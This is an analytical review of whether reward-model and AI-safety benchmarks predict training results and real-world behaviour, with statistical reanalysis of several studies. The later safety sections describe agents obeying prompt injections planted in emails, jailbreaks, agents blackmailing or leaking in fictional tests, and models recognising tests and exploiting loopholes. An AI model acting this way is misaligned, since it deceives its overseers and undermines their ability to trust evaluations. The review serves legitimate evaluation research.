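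The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. The unmodified Llama model they started from scored 1178, and four of the nine policies scored lower, though not significantly. Noise in the votes was not a serious problem, because the 95% intervals reached about 10 points to either side, while the standard deviation between the nine policies was 17 points. That implies a reliability of about 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96 on the correlation.

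Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the metric could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

The figure also came from a search over many correlations. One grid crosses five metrics with five benchmarks, and another crosses seven metrics with seven categories of human votes, for 74 cells in total. The researchers repeated both grids with Arena scores adjusted for answer length and formatting. They also tried different ways of combining categories, and a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted best, with a correlation of 0.80. The best of 74 independent, useless metrics would typically reach 0.75 over nine reward models. The real metrics overlap heavily, so chance alone would usually produce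 less than that. Accuracy, which did best on the human votes, is also the metric most researchers would have picked beforehand.

In the published scores, overall accuracy on the human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores, just above the 0.67 needed for significance. This check avoids the search because it involves no choice of category. Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers had helped to develop. These two have the highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation over the remaining seven reward models is 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85.

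Frick and colleagues also scored each reward model by how well it ranked the 20 language models whose answers people had voted on. This score had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies, which runs against the usual preference for model-level measures. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the language models most accurately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs (56.6%) and produced one of the weakest policies. DPO uses a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's ability to rank language models on average is of little use there.

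### What choosing the top scorers does

Frick and colleagues also found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the quality of the trained policies. They had chosen popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart.

That choice restricts the range of RewardBench scores and so pulls the correlation towards zero, but selecting on the score alone would not turn a positive correlation negative. With nine reward models, a negative correlation could arise by chance. It could also arise from selection on popularity, which is a collider if reward models become popular either because they score well on the benchmark or because they train good policies. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, which would raise scores without improving the policies. Later work on the benchmark's successor provides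 some support for this last explanation, since scores on the old and new versions agreed less for public reward models than for ones the benchmark's own researchers had trained.

The negative correlation is therefore a reason not to use RewardBench scores to choose between leading reward models. The panel contained no bad reward models, so it could not test whether RewardBench separates them from good ones. Their absence probably also lowered PPE's correlations, and a broader panel might have given a correlation above 0.77.

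### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) succeeds RewardBench and contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

The researchers first compared RewardBench 2 scores with performance in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model built on Llama 3.1 8B, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven common benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the picked answers. The 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but they are not, because the researchers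 trained many of them from a handful of base models. Even a much smaller effective sample size would leave good evidence of a strong relation.

The result applies to a fairly weak generator. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but most of the 16 answers were then correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Results on the different tasks also stopped correlating with each other. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT because its answers varied more in quality. That choice was sensible, but a developer whose model already answers most prompts correctly cannot assume that the 0.87 correlation applies to that model.

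### The same benchmark with PPO

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 different reward models and measured each policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. They concluded that the benchmark is a rough guide to policy performance among low-scoring reward models, that performance levels off among decent ones, and that a mismatch between reward model and policy can hurt performance.

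The paper publishes the scores for all 17 reward models, so anyone can recalculate the correlations. The table gives Pearson correlations between the RewardBench 2 score and each outcome, calculated from those scores.

| Reward models included | Number | With best-of-N | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the lowest scorer | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the three deliberately bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
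| Only good ones that match the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The researchers trained three of the reward models on reversed preferences to make them bad. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and PPO with it reduced the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. This one reward model accounts for most of the positive correlation. It is evidence that the benchmark can detect a broken reward model, but few developers need a benchmark for that.

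Without the three bad reward models, the correlation with PPO is as strong as before but negative, with an interval from −0.91 to −0.31. Across the same 14 reward models, the benchmark scores have a correlation of +0.65 with best-of-N. A benchmark validated only with best-of-N could therefore lead a developer who uses PPO to choose the worse reward models in this panel.

The negative correlation comes mainly from five reward models that scored well on the benchmark but did not match the policy. Three started from a different language model than the policy did, and two were trained only on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The other nine matched the policy in both respects. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. For these nine, the correlation between benchmark and policy scores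 is −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so the metric could be either useful or misleading. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, so the policies' scores may understate the differences between the reward models.

Other benchmarks did no better on these nine. The correlation with PPO results, calculated from the same table, is −0.10 for the original RewardBench, 0.12 for accuracy on PPE's human votes, and negative for the other two benchmarks in the table.

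For PPE, this is a replication with new reward models, using PPO instead of DPO and measuring the outcome with benchmark tasks instead of human votes. Two panels of nine reward models are too small to establish that the replication failed, although the drop in correlation from 0.77 to 0.12 looks like a failure. Fisher's test for a difference between correlations from separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.12.

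### The lineage of the reward model

Malik and colleagues attribute much of the loss under PPO to lineage, meaning the language model from which the reward model started. A comparison in their data supports this well. The table lists six reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. "Both" means the Tulu and Skywork preference datasets combined.

| Preference data | Starting model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
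|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Tulu 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Both | Llama 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Both | Llama 8B Instruct | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu 8B SFT | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu | Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

With the same data and settings, starting from Llama instead of Tulu raised the benchmark score and the best-of-N result but lowered the PPO result by three to six points. The loss persisted when the researchers repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because these comparisons change only the starting model, they are better evidence than a correlation across all 17 models.

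Every PPO run trained the same Tulu policy, so the results cannot distinguish a mismatch between policy and reward model from some defect of Llama-based reward models under PPO. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would separate the two explanations. If a mismatch is the cause, sharing a base model does not seem to be enough to prevent it, since Tulu and Llama 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model.

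Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models that shared a starting model ranked answers from that model, or a close relative, somewhat higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards answers that resemble Llama's as well as towards better answers. The researchers did not test whether this happened in the PPO runs.

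They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the top reward model. A validation study should therefore compare recipes, each applied to the policy's own starting model. The nine matched reward models are the closest available approximation, and across them the benchmark did not detectably predict the PPO result.

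### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still produce little improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can happen when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write.

PPO and similar methods raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of those below it. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the score lies from the average. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely answers almost the same score. The adjustments are then tiny. The reward variance for a prompt is

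V = average of (r − r̄)² over answers sampled from the policy

where r is an answer's score and r̄ is the mean score.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, with equal probability and increasing quality. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and uses the rest of its scale for answers that the policy almost never writes. Its pairwise accuracy on the three answers is 100%, but the variance of its scores, V, is only 0.00007. Another reward model scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. Its accuracy is 67% because it ranks the second answer above the third, but its V is 0.11, and training quickly moves the policy away from the worst answer. Multiplying all the first model's scores by a constant would not fix its low variance if the rare answers already occupy the ends of the permitted range.

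Razin and colleagues proved that, when training proceeds in very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average V over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The bound holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The proof shows that a small V makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. Because V depends on which answers the policy generates, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The best reward model can therefore differ between policies even if each reward model's accuracy is fixed.

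The theorem does not apply to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPE's version of DPO also used only the order, because it used the reward model to rank 16 answers. This is a reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-N and PPE's DPO results better than PPO results. The validation studies found this pattern, but other differences between the studies could also explain it.

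To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other sources, and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. They used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had these Pearson correlations with properties of the reward model.

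| Property | Correlation with gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The Spearman correlations in the same analysis are all values that six ranked items can produce, so the panel apparently consisted of these six reward models. With six models, the interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval for −0.28 runs from −0.89 to 0.69. The correlations also depend heavily on the sixth model. The five ordinary models rank in the same order on accuracy on the policy's own answers (0.587 to 0.660) and on reward variance (0.314 to 0.630), so they cannot show which of the two matters. Only the sixth model, which the researchers built for this purpose, separates them, with an accuracy of 1 and a variance of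 0.111.

The correlations therefore add little to the theorem, but the sixth reward model is informative as an experiment. It squeezes the true scores together, which leaves its accuracy at 100%, but true quality improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models improved true quality faster than the true scores did. With longer training, the policy began to exploit that model's errors and its advantage faded, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

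A second experiment trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but their true quality did not improve to match. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so choosing a reward model by variance alone is no better than choosing by accuracy alone. It is not known whether low variance explains the poor PPO results of the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2.

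### Checking whether the reasons are right

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also claims that a benchmark can predict the results of training. It studied generative reward models, which write a rationale before naming the better of two answers. Such a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it uses bullet points.

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had accuracies of 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and were equally close on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward kept rising. A language model also compared the rationales behind the reward models' correct choices on HelpSteer3 with reference rationales. It rejected 59% of RRM-32B's rationales and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

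Lai and colleagues proposed the fidelity score, the share of test pairs in which a reward model chooses correctly and gives a rationale that matches the reference. On HelpSteer3, fidelity had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the average quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy.

The published coefficients are consistent with a panel of seven reward models, RRM-32B and the six below, if the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 55. "Choice only" means the researchers trained the reward model to make correct choices, and "R-Align" means they also required a matching rationale.

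| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, choice only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, choice only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

With seven reward models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.947 is 0.68 to 0.99, so fidelity is probably strongly related to policy quality in reward models like these. The interval for accuracy is −0.53 to 0.88, which is far too wide to support the claim that accuracy is a weak predictor.

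Fidelity's advantage over accuracy depends on RRM-32B. With all seven reward models, the Williams test gives t = 2.47, above the one-sided threshold of 2.13. Without it, over the six models in the table, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and t falls to about 0.55. RRM-32B does show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results. But the policy was a Qwen3 model, and RRM-32B comes from a different developer than the Qwen3 models, so lineage could explain its failure just as well as bad rationales could.

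Comparisons between reward models of the same size are more useful than the correlation. At both sizes, replacing choice-only training with R-Align changed accuracy by less than a point and improved the resulting policy by more than 2 points. Fidelity rose by 7 points for the smaller reward model and 14 for the larger. These results support R-Align as a training method but are weaker support for fidelity as a general metric, because choice-only training moved fidelity and policy quality in opposite directions at both sizes. Those changes in policy quality were at most half a point and may be noise.

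## Safety evaluations and behaviour elsewhere

Researchers can check a reward model benchmark by training a policy with each reward model and measuring the result. Safety evaluations are harder to check because they are meant to predict harm in use, which is rare, often goes unreported and depends on who uses the model. Researchers have therefore mostly compared safety scores with things that are easier to measure, such as general capability, other safety tests and behaviour after a change in training.

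### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how common this problem is, using 27 base models and 26 chat models with public weights.

To get one capability score per model, they ran the models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then took the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that varies most across the models. A model's capability score is

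w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z is a rescaled benchmark score and the squares of the weights w add up to 1.

This single number captured 71% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78% in the base models'. The shares are this high because the benchmarks correlate strongly with each other. If every pair of b benchmarks correlates at c, the weights are equal and the component's share is [1 + (b − 1)c]/b. The chat models' average correlation between pairs was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%.

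The table shows Spearman correlations between the capability score and some of the safety benchmarks. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 | 0.91 |
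| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

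About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues compared these correlations with 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks. That reference value is too low, because a composite score correlates more strongly with its components than they do with each other. The 12 benchmarks that make up the capability score correlated with it at 0.62 to 0.90, averaging 0.83. Against that average, MT-Bench is close to a typical capability benchmark, while Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, only matches the least typical one, a set of mathematics problems.

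The choice of metric can determine whether a safety property appears to track capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error, are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy on MMLU at 0.96, while the root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

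### What a correlation with capability leaves open

A high correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark fails to measure safety. Larger models may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA measures a real improvement caused by scale. Someone choosing between finished models benefits from that improvement whatever its cause. Ren and colleagues mainly argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scale will not solve, and that developers should not claim credit for improvements that come from scale. The correlations support that argument better than they support a claim that the benchmarks are invalid.

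Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The results also depend on which models are in the panel. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis does not change markedly when they use base models instead of chat models, but the correlation for human-written jailbreaks goes from −0.31 for chat models to −0.79 for base models. Developers have not trained base models to refuse, so the amount of harmful text these models produce may depend mostly on their ability. Refusal training varies between developers, which would weaken the correlation among chat models.

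The panel's 26 chat models come from only nine families, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. This reduces precision less than one might expect, because most families cover a range of sizes, and the published capability scores of two models from the same family correlate at only about 0.2. If errors within a family correlate at 0.7, the 26 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval for MT-Bench's 0.79 runs from 0.45 to 0.93.

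A bigger limitation is that the panel mostly compares small models with large ones. Among the base models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.97 with training compute, so the study cannot separate the effect of capability from that of size.

### Four benchmarks for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as an email account or a web browser. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, examined whether one agent-safety benchmark can replace another when a developer chooses a model. It covered up to 22 models from nine developers.

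In R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents' actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in the data an agent reads, such as an email, and check whether the agent obeys them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, so the comparison uses the other three benchmarks, which 18 models completed. The table shows four of those models.

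| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models has the highest score of all 18 on one benchmark. Noise in the test items cannot explain the disagreement, because each benchmark ranked the models almost identically on random halves of its items. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement does not make any of them invalid. But developers who treat one of these scores as a measure of "agent safety" will choose different models depending on which benchmark they use.

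### Patterns that disappeared as the panel grew

With the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With all 18, the correlation was +0.02. The researchers then drew random sets of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction in a quarter of them. That is about the share expected by chance, since roughly 27% of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models give a correlation that large.

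The estimated correlation is close to zero (+0.02), but eighteen models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

R-Judge's specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU over the first nine models. Fisher's formula for rank correlations gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.98 for that result, which excludes zero. But over 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. A team that stopped at nine might have published a warning that R-Judge actually measures knowledge.

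### Four ways to score the same answers

Whether R-Judge tracks knowledge also depends on how one scores it. Recall is the share of unsafe records that a model flags, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The benchmark's official score is F1. With precision as the share of flagged records that are really unsafe, its formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

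The table compares each score with MMLU and with a separate test in which agents in fictional scenarios can blackmail someone or leak information. The last column gives partial correlations, adjusted for a combination of MMLU and the science benchmark GPQA.

| R-Judge score | With MMLU (20 models) | With avoiding blackmail and leaks (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.16 | +0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | +0.19 |
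| F1 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| Recall | 0.40 | −0.46 |

A researcher could use the same answers from the same models to report that R-Judge predicts good behaviour or that it predicts bad behaviour, depending on which score they chose. A likely reason is that models differ in how readily they call a record unsafe. A model that flags nearly everything has high recall and low specificity, so anything related to how readily models flag records will correlate with the two scores in opposite directions. None of the four correlations in the last column is significant.

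F1 can also be fairly high for a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Such a program has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, which is 52.7%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70, because it missed many of the unsafe ones. If 80% of the records had been unsafe, the constant answer would have scored 0.89. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a constant answer always scores 0.5.

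### The correlation that held up

AgentHarm did predict one separate outcome. The researchers gave the models 50 harmful requests from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, under each of three jailbreaks. Across 19 models, AgentHarm's safety score had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to these requests, after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA. Resampling whole developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

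This was the strongest of nine comparisons between safety scores and outside measures, but its p-value of 0.0005 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. That p-value assumes that models from the same developer are independent, so the wide developer interval is safer to rely on. The correlation also remained positive when each of the three jailbreaks was used alone (0.44, 0.62 and 0.70) and when another model's count of refusals replaced the AgentHarm score (0.67).

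Missing data are a greater concern, because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. The researchers tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But in the least favourable case, the developer interval widened to between −0.22 and 0.90.

Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement supports using AgentHarm only to predict how a model will respond to other harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was just 0.13, so developers have little reason to expect it to predict whether a model will misbehave unprompted.

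The other null results are only weak evidence that no correlation exists. With 18 models, the study had about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and the true correlation had to be 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. The test of blackmail and leaks was also noisy. Its estimated reliability was 0.70, so even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.84. The researchers ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

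In a later test of 40 models, avoidance of blackmail and leaks differed widely in ways that capability does not explain. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but safety scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and these safety scores ranged from −1.00 for Mistral's four models to +0.71 for Anthropic's five. These groups are too small to establish a trend for any one developer, but the results give little support to a general rule that safety rises or falls with capability.

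### Twelve newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of twelve newer models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules or ethical constraints to meet a performance target.

They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W. For each model, one adds up its ranks on the k benchmarks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean, then

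W = 12S / [k²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. If the rankings are unrelated, W averages 1/k for k benchmarks, which is 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 over the 11 models with complete results (p = 0.94), and concluded that there was no evidence of agreement.

One of the four rankings contained almost no information, because on InjecAgent 10 of the 11 models never obeyed a planted instruction and the other did so in 2% of cases. W is about 0.19 when calculated from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank and the usual adjustment for ties. This is still below the average expected by chance, so these figures support the same conclusion.

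GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed none of the planted instructions on InjecAgent but all of them on AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test the same weakness. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, was the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues explain the perfect attack rates by saying that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, but this does not fit the same models' results on InjecAgent. A reversed score would produce the same pattern, and the published figures do not rule one out. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking would raise W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), changing the finding from no agreement to moderate agreement.

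Two safety benchmarks can disagree because they use different prompts or because they score answers differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) separated these effects by applying the scoring methods of five benchmarks to the prompts of all five, with 13 open models. The scoring methods introduced more variation than the prompts. A validation result therefore applies only to the scorer it used, as with automatic judges of chat models. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on categories that depend on context, such as privacy and hate.

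### Harmless because incapable

An agent can avoid causing harm by making a safe choice or by failing to do anything. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer in only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 cases, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116. Its score rises to 74% if the unusable answers count as resistance and falls to 12% if they count as failures. AgentHarm likewise treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help explain why this small model had the best score of the 18 on that benchmark.

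In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They collected 700 moments from real phone sessions when the next action could cause harm, such as when a page asked for payment before a download. At each moment, an agent could take the safe action (for example, asking the user), take the unsafe action (paying), or do neither. The table shows results for four of the eight agents they tested, using the 684 moments that a program could score. The second column gives each agent's success rate on ordinary phone tasks, and all figures are percentages.

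| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe, when it did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

A test that counted only unsafe actions would rate AutoGLM slightly safer than Gemini, although AutoGLM took the safe action less than a third as often.

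Across the eight agents, success on ordinary tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with taking either relevant action, but only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. Eight agents are too few to support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. The 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.56 to 0.81, and excluding AutoGLM raises that correlation to 0.71.

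The correlation also depends on the choice of safety score. In calculations from the published results for all eight agents, ability has a correlation of about 0.62 with the share of moments at which the agent took the safe action, but about −0.01 with the share at which it avoided the unsafe one. The correlation of 0.24 comes from the last column of the table, which covers only the moments at which each agent managed to act. A weak agent may manage to act mainly at the easier moments, which would inflate its score.

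An experiment in the same study gives firmer evidence. When the researchers removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, and the share of cases in which the agents took neither action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The unsafe rate fell because the agents could no longer see the screen, not because they had become more careful.

Safeguards outside the model can also produce a good score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their developers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores apply to the developers' services and can't be used to predict how the models would behave without those filters.

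### Training on cases like the test

Training experiments can show whether raising a safety score also improves behaviour on other tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report such experiments on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas and recorded how often it misbehaved.

Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits. Other kinds of training carried over better. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though it had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

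As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, a good score on this test therefore means different things depending on how the developer obtained it. The test may still be informative about models not trained on similar cases. A developer who compares models on a safety test needs to know what they were trained on, which other companies seldom disclose in detail.

The experiments covered one company's older models, and the audits were also tests. They support the claim that a safety score can improve without better behaviour elsewhere, but they do not show how safety scores or audit results relate to behaviour in use.

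### Behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. It also reports that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier.

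If models can recognise tests, agreement between two safety tests is weaker evidence of how the models behave in real use. Suppose every model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations in real use, but half of the models recognise tests and behave perfectly in them. Those models score 100% on any safety test and the rest score about 90%. Scores on two such tests will correlate strongly, even though all the models are equally safe in real use. The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test could be partly due to some models recognising both tests.

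Comparing scores with harm in deployment would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and listed the lack of validation against real incidents among the field's main weaknesses. Thirty-four of the 40 run in a sandbox, a simplified environment cut off from real systems, and only one runs in a live environment.

A study of incidents would have to allow for how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that a 1% failure rate matters much more for a common kind of request than for a rare one. For example, if one kind of risky request makes up 10,000 of every million requests and another makes up 100, a 1% failure rate on each produces 100 failures of the first kind and one of the second. A benchmark that gives the two kinds equal weight would treat those failure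 rates as equally important.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, common kind | 1% | 4% |
| Failure rate, rare kind | 9% | 2% |
| Benchmark average | 5% | 3% |
| Failures per million requests | 109 | 402 |

Model Y looks safer on the benchmark but fails nearly four times as often in use. Y could still be the better choice if the rare kind of failure is far more serious, so a fair comparison would also have to weight incidents by severity.

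Such a study would also need many incidents per model. Suppose that, given equal use, the models' expected incident counts have a mean of four and a standard deviation of two, and so a variance of four. If incidents occur independently, chance adds a variance equal to each model's expected count, which averages four. The actual counts would then have a reliability of 0.5, and even a perfect safety score would correlate with them at only about 0.71. With ten times as much use, the reliability would rise to 0.91 and the correlation to 0.95.
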